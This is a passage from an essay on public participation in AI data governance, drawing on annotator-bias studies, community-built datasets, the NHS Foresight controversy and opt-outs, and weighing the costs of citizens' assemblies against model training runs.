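Studies of annotators bear more directly on data decisions, because labels determine what a filter removes and what a model learns to avoid. They provide good evidence that different people produce different labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A filter trained on their labels would tend to remove text in African American English, the speech of people it was meant to protect.

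These differences can change a system's decisions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a toxicity classifier that predicts how each annotator would label a comment. Whoever runs the system specifies what kinds of annotators should be on a "jury", and the classifier follows that jury's predicted verdict. People who moderate online discussions chose more diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

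Reserving seats for each demographic group would not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that accounting for characteristics such as age and gender did not significantly improve predictions of individual annotators' labels. People within a group disagree a great deal, so a company that hired two women and two men to label its data could not assume that it had captured what women and men think.

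Better instructions can also change labels without changing the annotators. In an earlier experiment, described in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) told some annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English. These annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The company's own staff could have added that instruction, but only after noticing the problem, which outsiders might have pointed out sooner.

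A diverse group of annotators also makes little difference if the options they choose between are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the usual methods for collecting preferences fail to capture major differences in values around the world because the candidate answers are too similar. If four answers to a question about caring for elderly parents all recommend independence, an annotator who thinks families should live together can't express that view. The researchers instead prompted models to give different answers, and collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Using more varied answers greatly improved how well training methods learned people's varied preferences.

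*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses an existing collection of people's ratings of AI answers in a way that makes the raters approximate the US adult population. To compare the resulting models, an AI judge ranks their answers to 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles of the 2023 public constitution. A developer who preferred different principles would not accept this as a neutral test. The principles also came from a sample of the same population, which could favour models trained to reflect it.

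None of these annotators had authority over the project. The researchers chose the material, the questions and the method of combining answers. The studies therefore measure the effect of asking different people, which a company can do under conventional data governance.

### Datasets that communities helped to build

Community-built datasets offer more direct evidence about whether outside involvement changes the data. *Terms of Care* lists three that people with disabilities helped to collect. ORBIT has videos of everyday objects filmed by people who are blind or have low vision, StammerTalk has speech from people who stammer, and ASL Citizen has American Sign Language signed by deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

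Models trained on general datasets work badly for these groups. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 versions of CLIP, a widely used image-recognition model trained on web pictures. Its accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on images taken by blind and low-vision people, including those in ORBIT, than on images from the web. One reason was that the model was worse at recognising objects such as guide canes and braille displays. In some cases, as few as five example images of an object reduced the gap. This is strong evidence that relevant data helps, but researchers could have collected those images without giving anyone a vote on how the data was governed.

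ASL Citizen contains about 83,000 videos of 2,731 signs, which 52 people recorded at home or wherever they chose. Desai, Berger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on it to look up signs in a dictionary. For signers who were not in the training data, the model ranked the right sign first 63% of the time and in its top ten 91% of the time. The contributors were fluent signers using their own cameras, so the recordings resembled the videos dictionary users would submit. Some of the researchers were deaf, which probably improved the design. But the research team chose the list of signs, and most contributors only recorded them.

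People who stammer had a larger role in the StammerTalk dataset, because their own organisation helped to lead the work. Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) report in *AS-70* that training two existing speech-recognition models, Whisper and HuBERT, on these Mandarin recordings significantly improved how well they handled stammered speech. The transcripts also include repeated sounds and words as people spoke them. Ordinary transcribers often leave these out, which teaches a model to delete them. Community control might affect this choice, since some speakers want an accurate record of how they talk. The models could still have improved simply because they were trained on stammered speech, regardless of who led the project.

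Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) describe how members of Masakhane, many without formal training in the field, built translation systems for more than 30 African languages and had people evaluate about a third of them. Participation clearly widened the range of languages, because members worked on the ones they spoke. But members trained most of the early systems on translations published by Jehovah's Witnesses, which contain little of the language used in news or medicine.

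A later project that included many Masakhane members collected more suitable text, in the form of news translations in 16 African languages. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best way to extend translation to a new language or subject was to train a large existing model further on a small amount of high-quality translation. A few thousand good sentences from fluent speakers can therefore improve translation more than a much larger amount of unsuitable text. Producing those sentences requires fluent speakers, but the result doesn't depend on whether they also control what happens to the dataset.

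Large companies can achieve much of this by paying speakers. For *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid people to record languages with little existing data. Its speech-recognition system covers more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10 in every 100 characters wrong for 78% of them. This result cannot be compared with Te Hiku Media's 10% error rate, which counts whole words, but it weakens the claim that speakers of a small language must control their own data to get a usable tool.

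### Separating relevant data from shared control

To measure the effect of shared control, the company with the patient forum would need three datasets of equal size: general web pages about illness chosen by its staff, forum posts chosen by its staff, and forum posts chosen by forum members. Comparing models trained on the first two would measure the value of more relevant data, and comparing models trained on the second and third would measure what members' control added. The results from ORBIT, ASL Citizen, StammerTalk and Masakhane mostly concern the first comparison.

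Shared control might still make relevant data easier to obtain. Speakers may have trusted Te Hiku with recordings that they would have refused to give a company. A test with datasets of equal size would not measure this advantage. A fairer test would give a project with shared control and one without it the same budget, then compare the data they collect.

A company would probably also have made some individual decisions differently. Te Hiku delayed a speech model that mishandled local pronunciations, and this improved the model. The dwarfism organisation banned pharmaceutical uses of its photographs, which restricts who may train a model but cannot improve a benchmark score and was not intended to.

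The photographs that the disability organisations in *Terms of Care* collected could eventually provide a better test. Two disability experts reviewed images that a commercial generator produced from 662 prompts and found more defects in its depictions of people with dwarfism and of blind and low-vision people than in those of other disabled groups. Researchers could train one copy of a generator on an organisation's 400 photographs and another on 400 that professional annotators chose to represent the same community. Community members who had not helped with either set could then judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Because the sets are so small, this experiment would cost far less than training a second BLOOM.

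Individual opt-out, by contrast, has probably had almost no effect on models so far. The repositories that BigCode removed from The Stack at their owners' request were a tiny fraction of the dataset, and a model trained with them would be very hard to distinguish from one trained without them. This is reassuring for developers who worry that opt-outs will damage their models, but owners who object to the use of their code may not care whether removing it changes the model.

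## Do projects that leave people out lose trust and data?

An organisation may have a selfish reason to involve outsiders even if it doubts they will improve its model. People who feel left out can object until the project stops or withdraw their data, and either might set the project back more than consulting them would have. Much of the evidence comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), which has repeatedly tried to bring patients' records together for research and planning. Most of these programmes did not train AI models, so they are evidence only about decisions on collecting and reusing data. Foresight did train one, which makes it the most relevant case.

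### A Covid dataset and a general model

Foresight uses a patient's past diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions to predict their next medical events, much as a chatbot predicts words. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, inside a secure environment that NHS England controls. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and held over 10 billion events. A project poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives totals of 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

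Some of the data came from GPs, England's family doctors, through a collection that the NHS set up in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only. It included every patient's coded GP history unless the patient had opted out at their own practice. England also has a national opt-out from research and planning, but the NHS did not apply it to pandemic work. The training data could therefore have included the records of patients who had used only the national opt-out.

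The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025 and said it might predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. They could use it only for Covid-related research (Digital Health News, *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, 2025).

Doctors' representatives soon objected. A joint committee on GP computing, run by the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA), with the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), said it had not known that GP data collected for Covid research was being used to train an AI model. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June that the committee had asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer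 carried out a review.

### What NHS England and its partners had approved

NHS England replied that a GP advisory group, whose members include the BMA and the RCGP, had reviewed the data-sharing agreement. That can be true even if nobody told the doctors about Foresight, because the agreement covered a programme of Covid research run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a separate group that advises on requests for NHS data, shows that the GP group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021.

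Foresight began later, in 2023, according to the privacy campaigners medConfidential. They found no sign in the published minutes that either advisory group had considered it before the launch. Under the programme's rules, a board at the Data Science Centre approved each new project. The doctors' representatives had discussed a programme of Covid research, and another body apparently decided that training a general medical model fell within that programme.

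Patients did have some involvement. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's launch statement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, says members of the public were helping to approve and shape the research. The British Heart Foundation's statement, under the same title, quotes one of them, who had helped review and approve the project and welcomed its "focus on transparency". Neither statement says how many people took part, what they learned about the Covid-only limit, or whether they could have refused.

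NHS England's data advisers heard about the project on 15 May, after the launch. Officials told them that this use of data was new and that work on how to govern such projects was under way, according to NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025).

### Would a patient panel have prevented the pause?

A patient panel would probably not have prevented the pause, since patients had already reviewed the project and the doctors objected anyway. Each GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records, so GPs could be liable for misuse. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP (2025), said GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its original scope. Patients on a panel cannot take over that responsibility. Showing the proposal to the GP advisory group would have taken little effort, and the doctors would have raised any objections before anyone trained the model.

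A panel might still have helped if someone had asked it whether Foresight counted as Covid research, which was a more useful question than whether the research sounded worthwhile. On 12 June the Advisory Group for Data considered that question for eight other projects in the same programme. Those present included specialists in ethics and data law, a lay adviser and NHS England staff. They supported four projects and did not support the other four, mainly because Covid was not central enough or the purpose was too broad. Foresight's stated uses included predicting heart attacks and planning services, so it might well have failed the same test. The minutes do not separate the lay adviser's contribution from the others'.

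NHS England also had a standing public panel on health data. According to NHS England's *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel* (2025), the panel met on 30 June, about four weeks into the pause. Its agenda covered plans for a single patient record but not Foresight.

### Foresight since the pause

NHS England had already told the researchers that they could not start new projects under the Covid agreement, according to its *AGD minutes* (2025) for 5 June. In July, medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It alleged that Foresight was missing from NHS England's public register of data uses, had bypassed the usual advisers, and had relied on a decision that Health Data Research UK had no authority to make.

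The complaint also disputes that the records were anonymous. The NHS had replaced names and NHS numbers with a code, but other details remained. If a woman has given birth three times, the dates of those births are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognised them could find the rest of her history. The complaint accepts that the data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure environment, which greatly reduces this risk but does not remove it.

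Little about the official response is public. NHS England gave its advisers a confidential verbal update in August 2025 (NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025)). The following month, the regulator answered a request for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of the correspondence (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025)).

The researchers published a preprint in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no outputs from the model because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. medConfidential also says that nobody has since submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. *The Adolescent Health Study*, also by medConfidential, alleges that Health Data Research UK told the regulator it made no decisions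 about access, which medConfidential believes the preprint contradicts. These are an opponent's claims, and outsiders cannot easily check them without the investigation report.

Leaving out the GPs therefore delayed the researchers by more than a year, but the NHS did not lose the data. According to medConfidential, a new government Direction in 2026 allowed the pandemic GP records to be reused for purposes beyond Covid, which removed the restriction at the centre of the dispute. The project remains paused.

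### care.data and the 2021 collection

Two earlier programmes had run into trouble over GP records. NHS England launched care.data in 2013 to combine GP records with hospital data for research and planning. In January 2014 it sent a leaflet to households across England, but the leaflet had no opt-out form and many people did not remember receiving it. NHS England postponed the collection the next month, saying people needed more time to learn about the benefits and their right to object. The government closed the programme in July 2016, after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, proposed a new opt-out. By then about 1.2 million people had objected to the NHS's central data agency passing on their records. The agency had admitted in 2015 that it had not yet acted on about 700,000 objections.

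In May 2021 the agency's successor announced another collection, GP Data for Planning and Research, to start on 1 July. Patients had about six weeks to find out about it and opt out. Ministers moved the start to September, saying they wanted more time to talk to patients and doctors, and then dropped the date altogether. They promised not to begin until the NHS could delete the data of people who opted out after it was collected, had a secure environment for researchers, and had run a proper information campaign.

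More than a million people used the national opt-out in June 2021. The health minister James Frith wrote to MPs in August 2026 that the scheme had pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% of the population to above 5% (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). The starting figure looks too low, because in 2018 the NHS had carried over into the national opt-out the care.data objections of 1.2 million people, about 2% of England's population. The rise was still far larger than any since.

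| Programme | What happened to it | Opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| care.data | Postponed in 2014, closed in 2016 | About 1.2 million by 2016 |
| GP Data for Planning and Research | Postponed twice in 2021, then left without a start date | National rate rose above 5% |
| Foresight | Paused in June 2025 | Frith's figures show no separate rise |
| Federated Data Platform | Still expanding | About 20,000 in 2023 and 60,000 over four months in 2026 |

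### When opt-outs hit a different project

The Federated Data Platform is software from the American company Palantir that links data across NHS organisations. Frith attributed 60,000 recent opt-outs to media interest. That is only about 0.1% of the population, but Frith worried that mistrust of Palantir would make patients less willing to share data, and warned that the government's health plan might not deliver its benefits if they stopped sharing.

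These opt-outs have little effect on the platform itself. In an answer published by UK Parliament, the government explained that the national opt-out does not currently apply to the platform's products, mostly because they support patients' direct care. A patient who opts out in protest at Palantir therefore withdraws data from medical research instead. According to NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*, 139 hospital trusts were using the platform or preparing to. Mistrust does lead to lost data here, but much of the loss falls on researchers who had no part in choosing Palantir. That weakens the argument from self-interest, because an organisation can ignore objections when someone else loses the data.

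It is also uncertain how much damage opt-outs do. medConfidential (2026) points out that managers of the national cancer registry predicted that the opt-out would ruin their dataset, and it did not. The group adds that researchers would have publicised any serious effect on the pandemic data. medConfidential campaigns for people's right to opt out, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which also undercuts the warning that projects lose data when they exclude people. But a low overall opt-out rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 15% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients opts out, and just under 4% of everyone else does, the overall rate is still 5%. A model trained on the remaining records could work noticeably worse for that group.

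### The GPs' dispute of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the BMA urged GP practices to stop signing new voluntary data-sharing agreements and to review existing ones, with a view to ending some that served research or planning. It told them to discuss this with their patient groups. The BMA had good reason to think patients might approve, given the publicity about Palantir and about security breaches at UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data.

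This was also a contract dispute. The BMA's *GPs in England say progress made, but Government offer insufficient* (2026) reports that 99% of almost 17,000 GP members had rejected terms that the government then imposed. Their main complaint was unlimited demand for same-day urgent care. Restricting data put pressure on the government without breaching the contract or, the BMA said, harming patients. A better offer on workload might have ended the action without any change to how the NHS governs data, so the dispute is poor evidence that GPs restricted data because they were excluded from decisions about it.

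A second complaint, nine days later, was more directly about exclusion. The BMA (2026) said that its GP committee for England had taken no part in discussions on what form the single patient record would take, who could use it and why, or which company would run it. It also reminded patients that they could opt out of secondary uses of their data. NHS England had by then spent 15 hours deliberating with members of the public about the record, but this evidently did not satisfy the profession, which wanted to be consulted too.

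GPs can apply this pressure because the law makes them data controllers. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a proposal to move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. If that happens, projects that leave GPs out will face much less of this pressure, regardless of how it affects GPs' trust.

### Cases that point the other way

Some projects have involved few outsiders and kept their data. The NHS set up the pandemic GP collection in 2020 without a public deliberation, and Frith's account of rises in opt-outs mentions no rise that year. People may have accepted in an emergency what they would otherwise have opposed. GitHub carried on with its plan to train on Copilot users' data despite a hostile reaction. Many commercial datasets prompt no withdrawals, often because the people in them do not know they are included.

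Participation has not always protected projects. NHS England postponed care.data, then held public meetings and appointed an advisory group that included privacy campaigners, but the programme still closed. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs consulted thousands of residents about a digital district and proposed an independent trust to govern its data. After years of opposition over privacy, it abandoned the plan in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. UK Biobank suffered the consequences of poor security even though all its volunteers had agreed to join.

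OpenSAFELY is a more encouraging example. Researchers use this platform to analyse GP records by writing code that runs on the data, without seeing individual records. The BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential all have members on its oversight group, according to OpenSAFELY (2025). Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that NHS England was preparing to open OpenSAFELY to research beyond Covid while Foresight was being paused. The oversight group gave these likely critics a regular way to raise problems in private. They also had less to criticise, because the platform exposes far less data, so it is hard to know how much the group contributed.

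### Does deliberation make people more willing to share?

People who deliberate about health data often become more willing to share it. Participants in the OneLondon summit reported a large shift, but they had to recall their earlier views. Tully and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research* by questioning people before and after deliberation. They ran two three-day citizens' juries with 17 members each. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, including some who argued for wider use of records and some who argued against it. By the end, 17 of the 34 jurors had become more willing to support sharing for public benefit, and 2 had moved towards more patient control. In the final vote, 33 supported the use of records for research, and 24 of them wanted an opt-out.

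Half the jurors is a substantial share, but the study had no comparison group, and reading a balanced briefing at home might have changed as many minds. The study also measured only the jurors' opinions, not how other patients would react to hearing that a jury had met.

In a choice experiment, *Preferences of the Public for Sharing Health Data*, Johansson and colleagues (2021) asked people in Britain, Iceland, Norway and Sweden to choose between pairs of imaginary projects. The projects varied in who had collected the data, who wanted it and why, whether people would be told or could refuse, and whether a committee would review the transfer. All these features affected people's choices, and being told mattered most. This suggests that oversight can increase willingness to share, though the choices were hypothetical and the review committee need not have included any members of the public.

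Opinion polls cannot easily isolate the effect of participation. Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026) compares media coverage of NHS data with polling, including a nationally representative survey of 1,887 people. Such a comparison can show whether attitudes move with the news, but not what would have happened if a project had consulted people earlier.

The NHS could test this directly by writing to two randomly chosen groups of patients about the same new use of data, with the same safeguards. It would truthfully tell only one group that a panel including patients had approved the project and could stop it, then count how many people in each group opted out over six months. If the opt-out rates were 1% without the information and 0.8% with it, about 35,000 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would measure the effect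 of telling people about a panel. To measure the effect of the panel itself, the NHS would have to introduce panels in some areas before others.

### Why the English cases cannot settle the cause

Among projects that excluded the public, failures are much easier to find than successes. Newspapers covered care.data for years but seldom report on datasets that nobody objects to. If 100 programmes had excluded the public and only three had collapsed, those three would still dominate any list of examples.

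Comparing programmes by how much they consulted people can also mislead, because organisations tend to consult most when they expect trouble. NHS England began its large national deliberations after two GP data collections had failed. Someone making a simple comparison might find more participation among controversial projects and wrongly conclude that participation causes controversy.

Each failure also had other plausible causes. In the month that NHS England postponed care.data, it emerged that the NHS had supplied hospital records to a society of insurance actuaries. The 2021 scheme gave patients little time to opt out and no way to have their data deleted after collection. Foresight used data that the NHS had collected for a narrower purpose. Palantir might be unpopular even if many patients sat on a panel. Involving outsiders could have exposed some of these problems, but a competent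 lawyer or cautious manager could have noticed several of them too.

A school survey in Scotland shows the same difficulty. The Scottish government's Health and Wellbeing Census asked more than 130,000 pupils about subjects including bullying and sexual experiences. Half of Scotland's 32 councils withdrew over consent and anonymity. Pupils were told on the survey form that nobody would share their answers, but a government-created charity later advertised the data to outside researchers. After a public outcry, the government and researchers deleted data from the survey, according to medConfidential's account of BBC reports. This is the clearest case here of a project losing data it had already collected. The obvious explanation is the broken promise, which could have been kept without a panel.

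### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's attitude towards an organisation, and trustworthiness is whether the organisation deserves it by being honest and competent and keeping its promises. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that organisations should try to be trustworthy and give people good evidence of it, instead of simply trying to increase trust. Trust and trustworthiness can move in opposite directions. Before May 2025 few patients distrusted Foresight, because few had heard of it. Publicity and the pause may have reduced trust in the NHS while making its handling of data more careful.

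An organisation that cares only about trust may therefore prefer secrecy to participation. Relying on opt-out figures would encourage this, because a low rate, such as The Stack's, may only mean that few people know about the project.

Outside oversight can provide evidence of trustworthiness, but overseers can vouch only for what they know. The National Data Guardian (2026) said it had found a clear commitment to using data responsibly in the Federated Data Platform programme, which it said had taken its concerns seriously. Yet Digital Health News has reported that the Guardian had not known about Palantir staff's access to patient data on the platform and asked NHS England to explain how they gained it.

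Patients and doctors can judge a project's trustworthiness better from facts they can check. For Foresight, these include whether the project appears in the public register, which body approved it and when, and whether that body knew that the GP data was for Covid research only. Members of the steering group for England's national deliberations raised Foresight as a reason to take governance seriously, according to NHS England's *Steering group minutes August 2025* (2025). Publishing the investigation report would let patients and doctors see what went wrong, even if it made some patients trust the NHS less.

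## Can participation work at the scale, speed and cost of AI projects?

Sceptics doubt that participation can work when organisers do not know who will be affected. It developed in neighbourhoods, workplaces and other settings where organisers had a fair idea. Foresight used the records of one country's patients, and NHS England knew which doctors and advisory groups it could ask. A company that trains a general-purpose language model has no comparable list of people to consult, because its data comes from billions of people and its customers may use the model to draft a will, mark homework or describe a rash.

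Delgado and colleagues note that both geography and speed raise doubts about whether participation can work in AI projects. Datasets and AI systems cross many countries, and developers collect data and train models faster than most groups can organise a meeting. These doubts are older than modern AI. Two decades ago, the researchers Neumann and Star asked how far people could take part in any large design project.

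The number of people is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a random sample of 1,000 has about the same margin of error whether it represents 8 million people or 8 billion. The number of situations to consider is a bigger problem. A panel that met for four six-hour days and tried to consider 10,000 uses of a model would have less than nine seconds for each.

### Local methods and universal models

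*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes three tensions between commercial AI and community participation. Participatory projects distribute the development work that companies centralise. Companies prefer publics they can count, such as "US adults", while participatory projects work with people who see themselves as a group, as members of a patient forum might. Companies also tend to value public input because it improves the product, whereas the participatory tradition values it for its own sake.

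Young and colleagues think these tensions can be overcome. They treat scale as a measure of the infrastructure needed to extend a system to new places. Commercial AI grew because companies invested heavily in it, and participation would need investment too, perhaps in facilitators, translators and permanent local organisations. The comparison is useful, but companies built data centres because they expected to profit from them, and it is less clear who would pay for infrastructure that lets outsiders overrule a company. Young has since argued that affected communities can point developers towards real problems. This gives companies a reason to consult those communities, but a weaker reason to share control with them.

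Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains for general purposes and others adapt to particular tasks. Suresh and colleagues reviewed the main ways outsiders influence these models, including rating pairs of answers, helping to write rules (as in Collective Constitutional AI) and "red teaming", in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. Participants mostly had no say over what data the model learned from or whether the company released it. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far any community can shape a model meant for everyone.

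They blame this partly on incentives. Companies have largely avoided liability for what customers do with their models, and a community advisory board might criticise them in public. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) found related obstacles inside commercial AI labs, including cost, commercial secrecy and managers with other priorities.

Suresh and colleagues also blame the generality of the models. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in their own classroom, but much less about whether a general model should care more about "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions". This difficulty would remain even if a charity or a government built the model.

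BigScience is a partial exception, because fluent speakers chose sources and set filter cut-offs for a general-purpose model. But each worked on a language they knew, so the project succeeded by dividing a universal task into local ones. This fits the argument about generality quite well and suggests that some data decisions are easier to divide than decisions about a model's behaviour.

### A middle layer for doctors' notes

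Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer, the "subfloor", between the foundation model and its applications. Organisations in one field, such as healthcare or journalism, would use it to share data, technical tools and rules. Nonprofits, unions or local governments would own it, so it would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

One example is a tool that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. If it mistranscribes a patient because of their accent, the medical record may be wrong. The developer of the foundation model would have difficulty finding such errors because they depend on dialect and medical context, but a single clinic may have too few recordings of a dialect to test the tool properly.

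Patient groups could therefore form a coalition. A group in a mainly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and ask Black midwives which errors would be most dangerous in maternity care. A group for Asian-American immigrants might do the same for its members' accents and for mental health care. The coalition would pool the recordings to further train a shared speech model, and keep testing the model for the dangerous errors each group had identified. Each hospital would then decide with its patients and staff whether to use the model.

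| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Which accents to record, and who may use the recordings | The coalition |
| Which transcription errors to test for | The coalition |
| Whether to use the tool in a hospital | The hospital, with its patients and staff |
| Whether to record an appointment | The patient, if the hospital offers an opt-out |
| What data the original model learned from, and how to filter it | The developer |
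| When to change or withdraw the original model | The developer |

The coalition can train the model to handle an accent, but it cannot undo the developer's earlier choices. If the developer trained the original model on forum posts that patients wanted left out, every hospital tool built on that model would also be based on those posts. The coalition can keep using a version it has tested if it can download the model, but if it can only reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer may replace that version and leave the coalition to repeat its tests.

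A middle layer can sometimes put pressure on the developer. In another of Suresh and colleagues' examples, a journalists' union pools copyright claims, demands the removal of articles from training data, and negotiates payment for future use. Journalists can do this because they own something the developer wants and can threaten to sue. Patients would have similar bargaining power only if they controlled recordings that the developer could not easily get elsewhere.

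These examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI*, describes a similar but real project. Over two years, 30 community organisations in Montréal helped build a dataset about inclusive public spaces. They contributed 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. The dataset holds 37,710 comparisons between images, and Mushkani used it to adjust an existing image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. Residents then made 2,100 judgements comparing the adjusted model with the original. More than half (1,100) were neutral. Of the other 1,000, 700 favoured the adjusted model and 300 favoured the original.

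AI models change a lot in two years, and Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023. The dataset may stay useful longer than the model, since developers could use the same comparisons to adjust a newer model. But the organisations had no influence over the pictures originally used to train Stable Diffusion XL.

The middle layer also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for mistakes. The developer, the coalition and the hospital could each blame the others if a transcript left out an allergy. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a coalition with a very wide remit, such as the whole English language, could become as remote as the developer.

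### Four groups with a claim to one dataset

Narrowing the field does not settle who should speak for it. Suppose the company asks whether it may train a general-purpose model on the patient forum's threads about Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. Each child of an affected parent usually has a 50% chance of developing it, so a post about one person can reveal something about their family.

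| Group | A plausible answer | Basis of its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Creators, who wrote the posts | Yes, if the company shares the benefits | They did the work |
| Data subjects, including relatives described in the posts | No | They could lose their privacy without having posted anything |
| People affected by the model, such as newly diagnosed patients | Yes | They need good answers |
| Citizens at large | Yes, if insurers cannot use the model | They live under the rules that govern such data |

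Nobody has surveyed these groups, and the members of each would disagree with one another. Someone an insurer had turned down because of the model would also be affected by it, and might well say no. The groups also overlap, since one person can write posts, appear in other people's posts and use the model.

Organisers cannot use sampling to choose between these groups, because they have to decide which population to sample before they can draw a fair sample. A random panel of 100 UK residents would have about a 1% chance of including anyone with Huntington's disease, which affects roughly one person in 8,000. Organisers could reserve seats for each group, but they would have to decide how many.

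Suppose 80% of creators, 20% of data subjects, 90% of affected people and 60% of citizens would approve a project. If each group had a quarter of the seats on a panel, the project would pass with 62.5% in favour. If data subjects had half the seats and the other groups shared the rest equally, support would fall to 48% and the panel would reject the project, even though nobody had changed their mind. Giving data subjects more seats could be justified because they bear the privacy risk, but that is a moral argument, and a bigger or better-drawn sample would not settle it.

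Dividing the question may help. Data subjects could decide what counts as identifying information, while creators could negotiate the terms of reuse. But someone would still have to decide between a relative who might want a post removed because it describes their symptoms in detail and a newly diagnosed patient who might find it useful for the same reason.

Even when organisers agree on the population, they have to choose which characteristics the panel should share with it. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked 1,151 people in the UK which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, sharing the respondent's party mattered far more than any demographic characteristic, such as age or gender. For a climate assembly, sharing their level of concern about climate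 change mattered most. When the researchers showed a further 576 people both the party and the climate concern of each imaginary member, party mattered more than concern, and concern mattered more than every demographic characteristic.

Kalayci and colleagues then simulated drawing panels from their 1,151 respondents, treating them as a pool of volunteers. Panels that met demographic quotas, even with a quota for party, reflected the pool's views on climate no better than panels drawn purely at random. A quota for climate concern itself worked much better. A company that balanced a panel by age, region and ethnicity therefore could not assume it had also balanced attitudes to AI training. It would have to ask about those attitudes, as OneLondon did when it recruited people unwilling to share their data.

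Organisers can't add quotas indefinitely. The study's eight categories of party and four levels of climate concern already make 32 combinations, even without age or region. Like open meetings, participatory AI projects tend to attract mainly educated, tech-savvy people, as Bondre warns.

### What an assembly costs beside a training run

A full citizens' assembly is among the slowest and most expensive kinds of mini-public. In a 2020 review, the OECD found that assemblies averaged about 90 members, who met for about 19 days over 47 weeks. Costs vary widely. Climate Assembly UK, which met for six weekends in 2020, had 108 members and a budget of about £520,000, or roughly £4,800 per member. The French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 had 150 members and cost more than €5 million.

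NHS England budgeted up to £2 million for three rounds of public engagement on health data. Each round was to include a three-day deliberation with 120 people, ten one-day workshops and a survey of 1,000 people. Divided among the 360 people in the three-day deliberations, the full budget comes to about £5,600 each, but this overstates the cost of deliberation because the money also had to cover the workshops and surveys.

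BigCode's costs are harder to compare. Its governance card estimates that the project took the equivalent of six full-time staff, plus at least as much time from volunteers. If each staff member cost $200,000 a year including overheads, the staff would have cost $1.2 million a year. That figure includes engineering, so the governance must have cost much less.

The simplest AI cost to compare with these is renting chips for a model's final training run, which excludes staff, data and earlier experiments. BigCode's StarCoder paper reports about 320,000 chip-hours, which would cost $640,000 at $2 an hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same hourly price to estimate $5.6 million for its V3 model in 2024. Stanford University's AI Index estimates $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, also based on rental prices. The table converts pounds at $1.30.

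| Model | Chips for the final run | £520,000 assembly, as a share | £2 million programme, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | $0.64 million | 106% | 406% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | 12% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | $78 million | 0.9% | 3.3% |

Given these figures, cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies, whose recent models have generally needed far more computing than GPT-4. Google also reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, enough to fund nearly 90 assemblies on the scale of Climate Assembly UK. Small open projects are often the most willing to involve outsiders, but a single assembly could cost them more than training the model.

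One assembly would not be enough for a model with users worldwide. Running one in each of 100 countries would cost about $68 million at British prices, close to the estimated cost of GPT-4's chips. A company could reasonably object to paying that for every model, but the recommendations could apply to several models.

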